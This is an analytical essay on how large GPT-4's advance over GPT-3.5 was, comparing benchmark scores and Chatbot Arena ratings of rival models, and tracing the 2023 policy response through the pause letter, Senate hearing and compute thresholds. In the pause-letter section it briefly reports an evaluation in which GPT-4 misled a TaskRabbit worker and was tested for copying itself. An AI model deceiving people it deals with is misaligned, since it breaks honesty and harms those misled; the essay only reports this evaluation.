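Newer versions were sometimes worse at simpler language tasks. Ye and colleagues tested six GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on 21 datasets and found that performance did not improve steadily from one release to the next. In one task, the models read laptop reviews and judged whether the writer liked a particular feature. Given three examples, code-davinci-002 was right 97 per cent of the time (on only 100 reviews), text-davinci-002 85 per cent and gpt-3.5-turbo 91 per cent. The researchers attribute some of these losses to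 what OpenAI calls the "alignment tax", the ability a model loses when its developer tunes it to behave as people want.

The overlooked releases help to explain why ChatGPT seemed to come from nowhere. They explain little of the distance from there to GPT-4.

### GPT-4's checkpoints

OpenAI published no scores for the checkpoints from GPT-4's pre-training run. One could argue that these checkpoints are the missing intermediate models, and that the step would look smooth if everyone could see them.

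The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would look smooth if GPT-4's training checkpoints were included, but so would any other step. A training run starts with random parameters, so its checkpoints pass through every level of ability from gibberish to that of the finished model, including GPT-3.5's. The same would be true of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. The existence of checkpoints between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 therefore doesn't show whether the step was unusually large.

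Counting the unseen models makes OpenAI's internal progress look steeper. If GPT-4's training run lasted about 95 days, as a leak claimed, and used compute at a constant rate, it reached GPT-3.5's estimated training compute on about day 12. The checkpoint from that day was probably worse than GPT-3.5, so a somewhat later one would have been the first to match it. On these assumptions, OpenAI's best checkpoint went from GPT-3.5's level to GPT-4's in less than 12 weeks of 2022.

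Unlike a finished smaller model, the day-12 checkpoint had not yet gone through the small adjustments that come at the end of a training run. It also had too many parameters and too few tokens for its compute. By the leaked figures of 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, it would have seen about 1.6 trillion tokens, or seven per active parameter, compared with 59 for the finished model. At the finished model's ratio, the same compute would have trained a model with about 78 billion active parameters on about 4.6 trillion tokens.

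A laboratory can partly correct for the first problem by copying a checkpoint and training the copy briefly with progressively smaller adjustments. The second problem remains because changing the size of the network afterwards would alter the model.

Checkpoints would be useful for a different question, how particular abilities developed during the run. On Hindsight Neglect, for example, larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Checkpoints could show whether GPT-4 went through the same decline early in training and, if so, when it recovered. They could also show how much warning developers would have of a dangerous ability. If the model went from failing a test to passing it easily between two weekly checkpoints, a laboratory that tested once a month could miss the change as it happened.

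The small models that OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's results were finished models, which makes them better evidence about the trend over compute. But they used much less compute than GPT-3.5, so they don't fill the gap between it and GPT-4.

### Systems that existed only in papers

Google described its model PaLM in a paper in April 2022 but did not let the public use it. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported that PaLM set a record on GSM-8K when its prompt included just eight worked examples. Google then trained PaLM further to make other models, including U-PaLM, Flan-PaLM (tuned to follow instructions) and Minerva (trained on mathematical and scientific text). DeepMind had a smaller model, Chinchilla. ChatGPT users could not try any of these models, though people who followed the research knew about them.

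OpenAI's technical report compares GPT-4 with two sets of earlier results. One consists of the best scores by other companies' language models that had seen only a few examples of the task. The other has the best scores by any outside system, including those that researchers had built or tuned for a single test. The table gives GPT-4's lead in percentage points (for DROP, in points of a similar score from 0 to 100):

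| Test | Lead over GPT-3.5 | Lead over best general model | Lead over best system of any kind | Best system of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 16.4 | 15.7 | 11.2 | Flan-PaLM |
| HellaSwag (everyday common sense) | 9.8 | 11.1 | 9.7 | ALUM |
| ARC (school science) | 11.1 | 11.1 | 9.8 | ST-MoE |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 5.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 | PaLM |
| HumanEval | 18.9 | 40.8 | 1.2 | CodeT with GPT-3.5 |
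| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 16.8 | 10.1 | −7.5 | QDGAT |
| GSM-8K | 34.9 | 33.2 | 4.7 | Chinchilla, tuned for mathematics |
| Average | 16.3 | 17.8 | 4.5 | |

GPT-4's average lead over the best system of any kind is almost three quarters smaller than its lead over GPT-3.5, but its lead over the best general model is no smaller. HumanEval distorts the average for general models, because OpenAI counted only other companies' models and PaLM was poor at programming. Without HumanEval, GPT-4's average lead is 15.8 points over GPT-3.5 and 13.9 over the best general model, so the published general models still explain little of the step.

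The main dispute is whether the specialised systems should count. Each of the seven tests has a different record holder, and none could have replaced the others. QDGAT could beat GPT-4 at answering questions about a passage, but it could not write a program or sit a law exam. The last comparison therefore sets GPT-4 against several specialised systems, each used only on its best test.

GPT-4's results in other languages also support the view that its advance was in generality. OpenAI translated MMLU by machine, and in 24 of 26 languages GPT-4 scored higher than the best earlier models had in English. These included languages with relatively little training text, such as Welsh and Latvian.

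But the specialised systems show what was already possible. The HumanEval record came from GPT-3.5 itself, helped by tests it had written, so it is evidence that GPT-3.5 had an ability that was hard to elicit, not evidence of an unreleased model. For GSM-8K, DeepMind had tuned Chinchilla on mathematics problems, trained a second model to judge answers, and used that second model both for reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many attempts. Someone who had read DeepMind's paper would have found GPT-4's score of 92 per cent less surprising than someone who knew only ChatGPT.

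GPT-4 was also partly specialized for GSM-8K, because OpenAI had included some of the benchmark's training set in the model's training data. Its 4.7-point lead over the tuned Chinchilla is too small to support a firm conclusion. OpenAI left out results for BIG-bench, another well-known benchmark, because parts of it had accidentally got into the training data, so its results don't include a comparison with Google's models on that benchmark.

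In the scores that Fu and colleagues collected, PaLM trails code-davinci-002 by about two points on MMLU, ten on the competition problems of MATH and 21 on HumanEval, so it hardly belongs between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some of its descendants did better. Flan-PaLM's record MMLU score is about a third of the way from GPT-3.5's to GPT-4's. With one answer per problem, Minerva scored 33.6 per cent on MATH, well over half of the way from code-davinci-002's 19.1 to GPT-4's 42.5. But although Minerva was a mathematics model, it scored lower than code-davinci-002 on the easier problems of GSM-8K.

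### Claude before and after its release

Anthropic, a company whose founders included several of the people behind GPT-3, had a chatbot called Claude months before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that the company trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only after the best publicly available models had come closer to it. This implies that Claude was clearly better than anything the public could use in 2022. Anthropic published this account on 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4 came out.

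NDTV reported in February 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had delayed because it feared starting an arms race. He thought the delay had probably gained the world "a few months" and had lost Anthropic the lead in the consumer market.

The two accounts agree, but both come from a company that benefits from looking capable and restrained, and neither includes a test score from 2022. Outsiders' measurements begin in spring 2023, after the release.

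The best known came from LMSYS, a research group based at the University of California, Berkeley. As LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains, a visitor to its website chats with two anonymous models side by side and votes for the better one. LMSYS turns the votes into Elo ratings. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, then:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude joined the Chatbot Arena leaderboard in its second week. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 2)* (2023) placed Claude between the two OpenAI models, and it stayed there through the summer. The August figures come from a copy of the table on Hugging Face (2023), a site for sharing models and data.

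| Ratings in 2023 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Claude v1 | GPT-4 | Share of the gap that Claude covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 1155 | 1224 | 1274 | 58% |
| 22 May | 1143 | 1195 | 1225 | 63% |
| 19 June | 1130 | 1178 | 1227 | 49% |
| Early August | 1122 | 1166 | 1206 | 52% |

In the first weeks, Claude won 32 of its 66 untied matches against GPT-4, but with so few matches, its true winning rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 61 per cent. GPT-4 won 79 per cent of its untied matches against GPT-3.5-turbo. That rate would correspond to a rating gap of 230 points, but the actual gap was 119 points, for which the formula gives only 66 per cent. The ratings may understate how much voters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5, because they combine results against all opponents and ties pull them closer together.

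The Arena also has a weakness that probably favours Claude. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023) concedes that visitors seldom ask hard questions and often can't judge the answers when they do. LMSYS found that even Vicuna, a free model with 13 billion parameters, could do as well as GPT-4 on easy questions. OpenAI also said that the difference between its models can be subtle in casual conversation.

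LMSYS therefore built a harder test, MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in eight areas such as writing, coding and reasoning. Each conversation has an opening question and a demanding follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), Claude is no longer in the middle, because it scored slightly below GPT-3.5-turbo. It did a little better on the opening questions (8.15 against 8.08) but worse on the follow-ups (7.65 against 7.81).

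LMSYS warns that GPT-4, which graded its own answers as well as those of other models, may favour its own writing and longer answers, and that it makes mistakes when it grades mathematics. LMSYS also found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the human judges agreed with each other. A bias towards its own writing could have widened GPT-4's lead, but it less obviously explains why Claude trailed GPT-3.5-turbo.

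Ordinary benchmarks put Claude above GPT-3.5 on most measures but nearer to it than to GPT-4. The table combines results from LMSYS, Fu and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023):

| Test | GPT-3.5 | Claude | GPT-4 | Share of the gap that Claude covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.94 | 7.90 (v1) | 8.99 | none |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 75.6% (v1) | 86.4% | 34% |
| GSM-8K | 74.9% | 81.8% (v1.3) | 92.0% | 40% |
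| HumanEval | 48.1% | 56.0% (v1.3) | 67.0% | 42% |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 54.4% | 54.2% (v1.3) | 68.7% | none |

The bar exam is an exception. Anthropic reports that Claude 1.3 answered 73.0 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, slightly below the 75.7 per cent that Katz and colleagues found for GPT-4. The two tests may have used different questions and prompts, but if Anthropic had released Claude 1.3 before GPT-4, GPT-4's most famous result would have seemed much less remarkable.

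All these scores come from versions of Claude that Anthropic released in 2023, after working on it for about a year, so the spring 2022 model was probably weaker. The shares in the two tables are therefore best read as upper limits on how much of the gap Claude had closed before GPT-4 finished training.

### Google's chatbots

Google had announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021. Many people first heard of it in June 2022, when Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that it was sentient. LaMDA had 137 billion parameters, fewer than GPT-3, and was probably not a hidden rival to GPT-4, although Lemoine's claim made it sound far more advanced than GPT-3.5. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public a week after GPT-4's release, at first using a light version of LaMDA.

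Two months later Google published PaLM 2. In Google's own tests, as listed by Fu and colleagues, the base model scored 78.3 per cent on MMLU, halfway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 34.3 per cent on MATH. If Google had finished training it before March 2023, it was another model between the two, but we can't tell from the scores when training finished.

The PaLM 2 chatbot that Google sold was much less impressive. In May 2023 LMSYS rated it at 1042, about 100 points below GPT-3.5-turbo and slightly below Vicuna. LMSYS's rough estimate was that it lost about a fifth of its battles by refusing to answer, and it often would not respond in languages other than English. LMSYS noted that casual voters punish a refusal more than a subtle mistake, so the rating exaggerates the model's weakness. But LMSYS also found the chatbot poor at simple reasoning, which voters' dislike of refusals does not explain.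 The version on sale was probably also smaller than the one Google had benchmarked.

Google therefore seems to have been closer to GPT-4 in its research than in its products. But two months after GPT-4's release, even Google's research results were well short of GPT-4's.

### How long rivals took to catch up

Any other laboratory with an unreleased model as good as GPT-4 had strong reason to release it in 2023. Amodei says Anthropic stopped holding back once the race had begun, but the model it released in March 2023 scored below GPT-4 on most tests.

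On individual tests, rivals caught up fairly soon. Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, 119 days after GPT-4. It scored 71.2 per cent on HumanEval, above the 67.0 that OpenAI had published for GPT-4, and 76.5 per cent on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. But Liu and colleagues had measured the GPT-4 that customers used at 88.4 per cent on HumanEval, so part of Claude 2's apparent success was due to OpenAI's low published figure. Claude 2 trailed GPT-4 on GSM-8K, with 88.0 per cent against 92.0.

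In early August, the Arena's voters rated Claude 2 at 1135, below the original Claude's 1166. A December update, also called *Chatbot Arena* (2023), put Claude 2.1 only six points above the June version of GPT-3.5-turbo and 35 below the June version of GPT-4. The newer GPT-4 Turbo was 64 points above that version of GPT-4.

Claude 3 Opus took first place in the Arena in an update on 26 March 2024, according to TechSpot's *GPT-4 loses its position as "best" LLM to Claude-3 in LMSYS benchmark*. Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* reported that this was the first time another company's model had led since GPT-4's launch. The update came 378 days after GPT-4's release, which is consistent with GPT-4's year in the lead on Epoch's index. In the same update, LMSYS reported that voters rated even Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, about as highly as GPT-4.

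Slow releases explain at most part of the delay. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* (2024) gives the models' knowledge cutoff as August 2023, so Anthropic can't have finished pre-training them before then. GPT-4 had finished pre-training in August 2022. Anthropic was therefore at least a year behind in training, unless it had another strong model that it never released, and none has come to light.

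### How much of the step remains

Chatbot users saw the whole step because they could not use the unreleased models. If Anthropic had released Claude in 2022, and it had already been as good as the Claude of May 2023, users would have had about half of the improvement by the Arena's ratings, or about a third by MMLU, before GPT-4 arrived. For readers of research papers, the step was already much smaller on GSM-8K and HumanEval, but not on broad knowledge or on the ability to do all these tasks with one model.

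The result is different for the internal frontier, where Claude is the best candidate for an intermediate model because Anthropic trained it after OpenAI had finished GPT-3.5 and before or during the GPT-4 run. Even at the upper limits from 2023, Claude leaves between about two fifths and all of the gap to GPT-4, depending on the test. Counting it splits one large step in 2022 into two smaller ones close together, but the advance is no slower, since the frontier still moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in five to eight months.

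Unreleased models don't make GPT-4 any less surprising for its training compute, but the step from GPT-3.5 can be compared with the steps between sizes of PaLM and LLaMA. Google trained versions of PaLM with 64 billion and 540 billion parameters on about the same amount of text, so the larger one took about eight times as much compute, the same as the estimated factor between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version of Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion parameters took about seven times as much compute as the one with 13 billion.

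| Pair of models | Increase in compute | MMLU scores | Gain in points | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 64 to 540 billion parameters | 8 times | 49.0% to 62.9% | 13.9 | 1.0 to 1.7 |
| LLaMA, 13 to 65 billion parameters | 7 times | 46.9% to 63.4% | 16.5 | 0.9 to 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 8 times (estimate) | 70.0% to 86.4% | 16.4 | 2.3 to 6.4 |

GPT-4's gain is ordinary when measured in points, but points are usually harder to gain near the top of the scale. The ratio of right to wrong answers allows for this. That ratio grew by a factor of about 1.8 for PaLM, 2.0 for LLaMA and 2.7 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 may therefore have improved somewhat more than an eightfold increase in compute would normally produce. The difference could come from better data or training methods, or from an error in the compute estimates, since a tenfold or 15-fold increase would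 also fit the evidence.

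## The public and policy reaction in 2023

When OpenAI released GPT-4, people were already arguing about chatbots. Murray (2023) recalls that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, and that in February Microsoft's chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. That chatbot ran on GPT-4, but Microsoft had not yet said so. Over the next eight months, researchers, regulators and heads of government responded in ways that people often put down to GPT-4. The texts they produced give a more mixed picture:

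| Event | Date in 2023 | Model named in the text or by the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Letter calling for a pause | 22 March | GPT-4 |
| Italian order against ChatGPT | 30 March | ChatGPT |
| News that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google | 1 May | mainly Google's PaLM, also GPT-4 |
| US Senate hearing | 16 May | ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Center for AI Safety statement | 30 May | none |
| White House voluntary commitments | 21 July | GPT-4, among others |
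| US executive order | 30 October | none |
| Bletchley summit declaration | 1 November | none |

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4's release. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, independent audits and legal liability for harm.

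The letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and much of its evidence also concerned GPT-4. To support its claim that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", it cited OpenAI's technical report and Microsoft's "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which had gone online that same day. The letter also warned of a race between laboratories in "recent months". That race had begun with ChatGPT's success and Microsoft's and Google's hurry to respond, although the letter doesn't mention ChatGPT.

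The limit was hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responded to the objection that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. It suggested using training compute as a stand-in, so that a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. But OpenAI was keeping GPT-4's compute secret, so a competitor who wanted to comply would have had to guess where the limit was. Epoch AI's later estimate of that compute spans a factor of five.

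According to The Decoder, the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Gary Marcus, the psychologist who had predicted GPT-4's weaknesses. The institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors by 31 March, and its website now shows 31,810 signatures. It admitted that some early names were false because the letter had leaked before the institute was ready to check them.

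No leading laboratory announced a pause. Altman told the Senate in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he did not present this as a response to the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) lists what had happened since the letter: the European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. The letter may have helped, but all of this also followed the release of ChatGPT, and the EU had been discussing rules for general-purpose AI even before that.

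### Italy's block and Hinton's resignation

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data on 30 March. Its press release, reprinted by VareseNews (2023), begins with a data breach on 20 March that exposed ChatGPT conversations and subscribers' payment details. The regulator objected that OpenAI did not tell people what data it collected and had no legal basis for collecting it. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the regulator also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although the service was meant for people over 13.

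None of these complaints depended on GPT-4. The breach came from a bug in the ChatGPT website, and GPT-3.5 made up facts about people more often than GPT-4 did. The regulator might have felt less urgency, though, without GPT-4's release and the heavy press coverage of AI at the time.

In *ChatGPT* (2023), Garante Privacy gave OpenAI until 30 April to meet its demands on notices, users' rights and the legal basis for processing personal data. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. In a November 2024 decision, the regulator fined the company €15 million, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

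Geoffrey Hinton's case is less clear. Hinton had done much of the early work on neural networks, and news that he had left Google broke on 1 May (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). The same day, he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that the shock had come from PaLM, because it could explain why a joke was funny. He said that for 49 of his 50 years in the field he had believed brains were better than anything he and his colleagues were building, but he now thought digital intelligence might be better. He had expected machines to overtake people in 30 to 50 years, and now expected it in five to 20.

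AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* instead attributes Hinton's change of mind to large language models, "especially GPT-4". Both accounts can be true, since Hinton spoke about GPT-4's wide knowledge in interviews that spring. But Google had published PaLM's explanations of jokes in April 2022, and Hinton could use PaLM before the public could. Like Bill Gates, who saw GPT-4 in September 2022, he was reacting to a model that most people had not tried.

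He also had ordinary reasons for leaving. He told Lazarus that he was 75, found technical work harder, and wanted to speak without censoring himself. He expected no pause, because he thought China would not join one. He blamed the race on competition, saying Google had held back its chatbots while it led the field but had to release them once OpenAI gave ChatGPT to Microsoft. OpenAI had asked its forecasters about a similar danger before launching GPT-4.

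### The Senate hearing

The Senate hearing on 16 May is the best record of what American politicians thought they were responding to. In the official transcript, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Senator Josh Hawley said that a year earlier "we couldn't have had this hearing" because the technology had not yet reached the public. But by May 2022 developers could already use text-davinci-002, and Google had published its paper on PaLM. Hawley was describing a change in public attention, and ChatGPT was the main reason for it.

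Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording of his cloned voice reading a speech that ChatGPT had written. Senator Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT whether Congress should regulate it. GPT-4 came up mostly in discussion of what the technology could do or how companies should test it. Senator Richard Durbin mentioned software that turned a sketch on a napkin into a working website, which closely resembles a demonstration OpenAI gave the day it released GPT-4.

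Many of the harms raised at the Senate hearing did not require a model as capable as GPT-4. Marcus described an open-source language model that seemed to have played a part in a suicide, and a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment. Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" was the loss of jobs. He and Durbin both said they did not want to repeat Congress's failure to regulate social media. That failure explains much of why the Senate acted within months. Fortune (2023) describes similar concerns outside the Senate, which began with teachers' panic about homework and spread to fears about jobs, copyright and falsehoods.

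The witnesses disagreed about what to regulate. Altman proposed a licence for models "above a threshold of capabilities", with tests before release. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted to regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for uses that could do people the most harm. IBM had argued for this for years. Marcus wanted a new cabinet-level agency and an international body. GPT-4 strengthened the case for Altman's approach, since a model that could pass a bar exam, write software and describe pictures has no single use to regulate. Congress did not enact his licensing proposal.

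### From warnings to government action

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed it. The Center later explained that it had wanted to show that there was a consensus about the risk, whereas the pause letter had called for a particular action. Because the statement doesn't mention any model or what existing systems could do, people who disagreed about GPT-4 could easily sign it. For the same reason, it is impossible to tell from the text whether GPT-4 influenced them.

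The White House was more specific. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, promised to have outsiders test new models, to protect the models' parameters from theft and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content. Some of the promises applied only to models more powerful than any yet released, and the document listed GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models that a new one would have to exceed. The American government was using GPT-4 as a threshold in much the same way as the pause letter had four months earlier, but it allowed companies to develop more powerful models if they took precautions.

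President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. According to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), its scope includes privacy, discrimination, jobs and the government's own use of AI, so most of the order had little to do with any one model. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had been impressed and alarmed by bad machine-written poetry, and by fake pictures of himself and cloned voices, neither of which GPT-4 produces.

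Two days later, Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. In their declaration, they defined these "frontier" models as ones that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. In November 2023 that meant GPT-4, though they did not name it. When the British government set up its AI taskforce in April, it had cited ChatGPT and Google's Bard to explain the technology to the public.

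ChatGPT largely explains why politicians were paying attention. GPT-4's influence shows in the more technical parts of the policy documents, where drafters had to specify which future systems they meant.

### Did the letter exaggerate?

Critics of the pause letter thought it repeated the companies' advertising. Narayanan and Kapoor, who had already questioned what exams measure in a model, replied within days that the institute had taken OpenAI's test results at face value. The first work the letter cites is a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, but they objected that phrases like "powerful digital minds" overstated what the technology could do and drew attention away from exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the fears altogether, according to the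 New Statesman.

The institute answered the charge of hype by repeating that current systems were competitive with people on a wide variety of tasks. It added that it knew of no natural law that would stop progress towards general intelligence. It conceded that "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," but said the consequences of being right were too large to ignore. It also denied that worrying about future systems meant neglecting present harms.

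Most of that answer concerns later models, and it does not resolve the critics' complaint about GPT-4. "Human-competitive" was a fair description of GPT-4's exam results, even after Martínez's correction placed it near the middle of first-time bar candidates. There was little evidence that the description fitted "general tasks". GPT-4 failed on more than 98 per cent of the software repairs in SWE-bench, and METR later put its time horizon at a few minutes. The institute also selectively cited the test in which GPT-4 misled a TaskRabbit worker, omitting the wider exercise's finding that the model could not copy itself or gather resources unaided.

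But people could sign without believing that GPT-4 was near-human. Marcus told the Senate that general intelligence was not close, perhaps 50 years off, and that people would one day laugh at how unreliable the AI of 2023 had been. He saw this unreliability as the danger, because companies were releasing these systems to millions of people. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he also complained that the American television programme had made almost no effort to question Hinton's claims.

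By 2025 the institute no longer used GPT-4 as a measure. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatures, calls for a ban on building systems far beyond human ability until scientists agree that such systems can be controlled and until the public supports building them.

### How GPT-4's compute became a legal line

The executive order was the first legal measure anywhere to use a compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. The order, as quoted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Companies that trained such models, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, the measures protecting the model and the results of its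 safety tests.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that the model poses no such risk despite the compute, and the Commission may also designate models below the threshold.

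| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the EU line | Multiple of the US line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.58 × 10²⁴ | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 50 | 5 |

The EU threshold falls between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, probably deliberately. The Commission wrote in its explanation of the law that the threshold captured the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and that the abilities of models above it were not yet understood well enough. The White House published no comparable reason for choosing 10²⁶. But it had told companies in July that it was concerned about models beyond GPT-4, and a threshold at nearly five times GPT-4's estimated compute is consistent with that concern.

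Both comparisons depend on an uncertain estimate. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4 runs from 8.2 × 10²⁴, just under the EU line, to 4.4 × 10²⁵, still less than half of the American limit. The EU also counts compute that Epoch's figure leaves out, such as fine-tuning and generating artificial training data, so GPT-4's total under the EU rules would be slightly higher.

The tenfold difference between the thresholds determines how many companies the rules cover. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many companies, including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a company both rules would affect, predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more models than it expected. A rough calculation gives similar costs. An Nvidia H100 chip running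 at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A run of 10²⁵ operations therefore takes about seven million chip-hours, which cost $14 million at $2 an hour, and a run of 10²⁶ costs $140 million.

Lawmakers had practical reasons for basing thresholds on compute. "The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance" points out that a developer can estimate compute before training, whereas nobody can measure a model's abilities until the model exists. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards, and a high threshold spares universities and small firms. The article also cites "occasional surprising leaps" in ability as a reason to examine large models closely even if their loss is predictable. It agrees with Wei in the dispute over emergent abilities.

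The paper recommends the threshold only as a first filter, because compute becomes a less reliable measure of ability as methods improve. It cites research which found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ operations ten months after OpenAI trained it. A fixed threshold therefore continues to cover models trained with as much compute as GPT-4 but soon misses some equally capable models trained with less.

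### What remains of the rules

President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office, in January 2025. The following month, xAI released Grok 3, the first released model that outside estimates clearly placed above the order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Before it was revoked, the order may have made companies report on models that were still in training.

The order is no longer in force, but California law still uses its 10²⁶ threshold. The state's legislature first put the figure into a safety bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A narrower successor, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models above the threshold to report serious safety incidents, and the largest of those developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

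The EU threshold is still law. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could start enforcing them with fines a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025, including GPT-4, which the threshold was meant to capture, have until August 2027 to comply.

The White House commitments never had legal force, and the companies meant them to last only until regulation covered the same issues. The Bletchley declaration was not binding either, but it led to further summits. The British government announced its AI Safety Institute around the time of the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute still tests new models.

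### Public opinion

The best comparison of public opinion before and after GPT-4's release comes from Pew Research Center surveys, which asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited or more concerned.

| Answer | December 2022 | August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 38% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 46% | 36% |
| More excited than concerned | 15% | 10% |

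Both surveys drew on Pew's standing panel and had about 11,000 respondents, so the 14-point shift over eight months is too large to be due to chance. On a near-identical question in November 2021, 37 per cent had been more concerned, so opinion had barely changed in the year before ChatGPT.

The timing of the surveys does not separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of ChatGPT. Pew ran the earlier survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when few people had tried it, so nearly all of the public's experience with both models came between the two surveys, as did the pause letter and Hinton's warnings. By summer 2023 only about 18 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, and OpenAI offered GPT-4 in ChatGPT only to subscribers. Most of the people who became more concerned had therefore probably read or heard about AI but never used GPT-4, at least knowingly.

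Many well-known polls from the spring and summer of 2023 can't show whether opinion had changed, because there are no earlier figures to compare them with. Pollsters began asking whether people supported a pause, or feared that AI would end humanity, only after the letter had made these questions topical.

### Forecasts of advanced AI

Researchers' expectations also changed, though a change in who was surveyed makes the comparison harder. In the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

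| | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 |
| Where they had published | two conferences | six conferences and journals |
| Even chance that machines can do every task | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction | 5% | 5% |

A similar survey in 2016 had produced a date of 2061 for the question about tasks. That date moved one year earlier over the next six years, then 13 years earlier in little more than one year. Some of the 13-year shift may come from the additional conferences, whose authors may already have expected earlier dates.

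The wording of the question affected forecasts more than anything that happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Respondents in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every occupation 69 years after they could do every task, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Comparing a 2022 answer about occupations with a 2023 answer about tasks therefore makes the expected date appear to have moved more than a century earlier. Although respondents in 2023 expected advanced AI sooner, their median estimate of the danger did not change.

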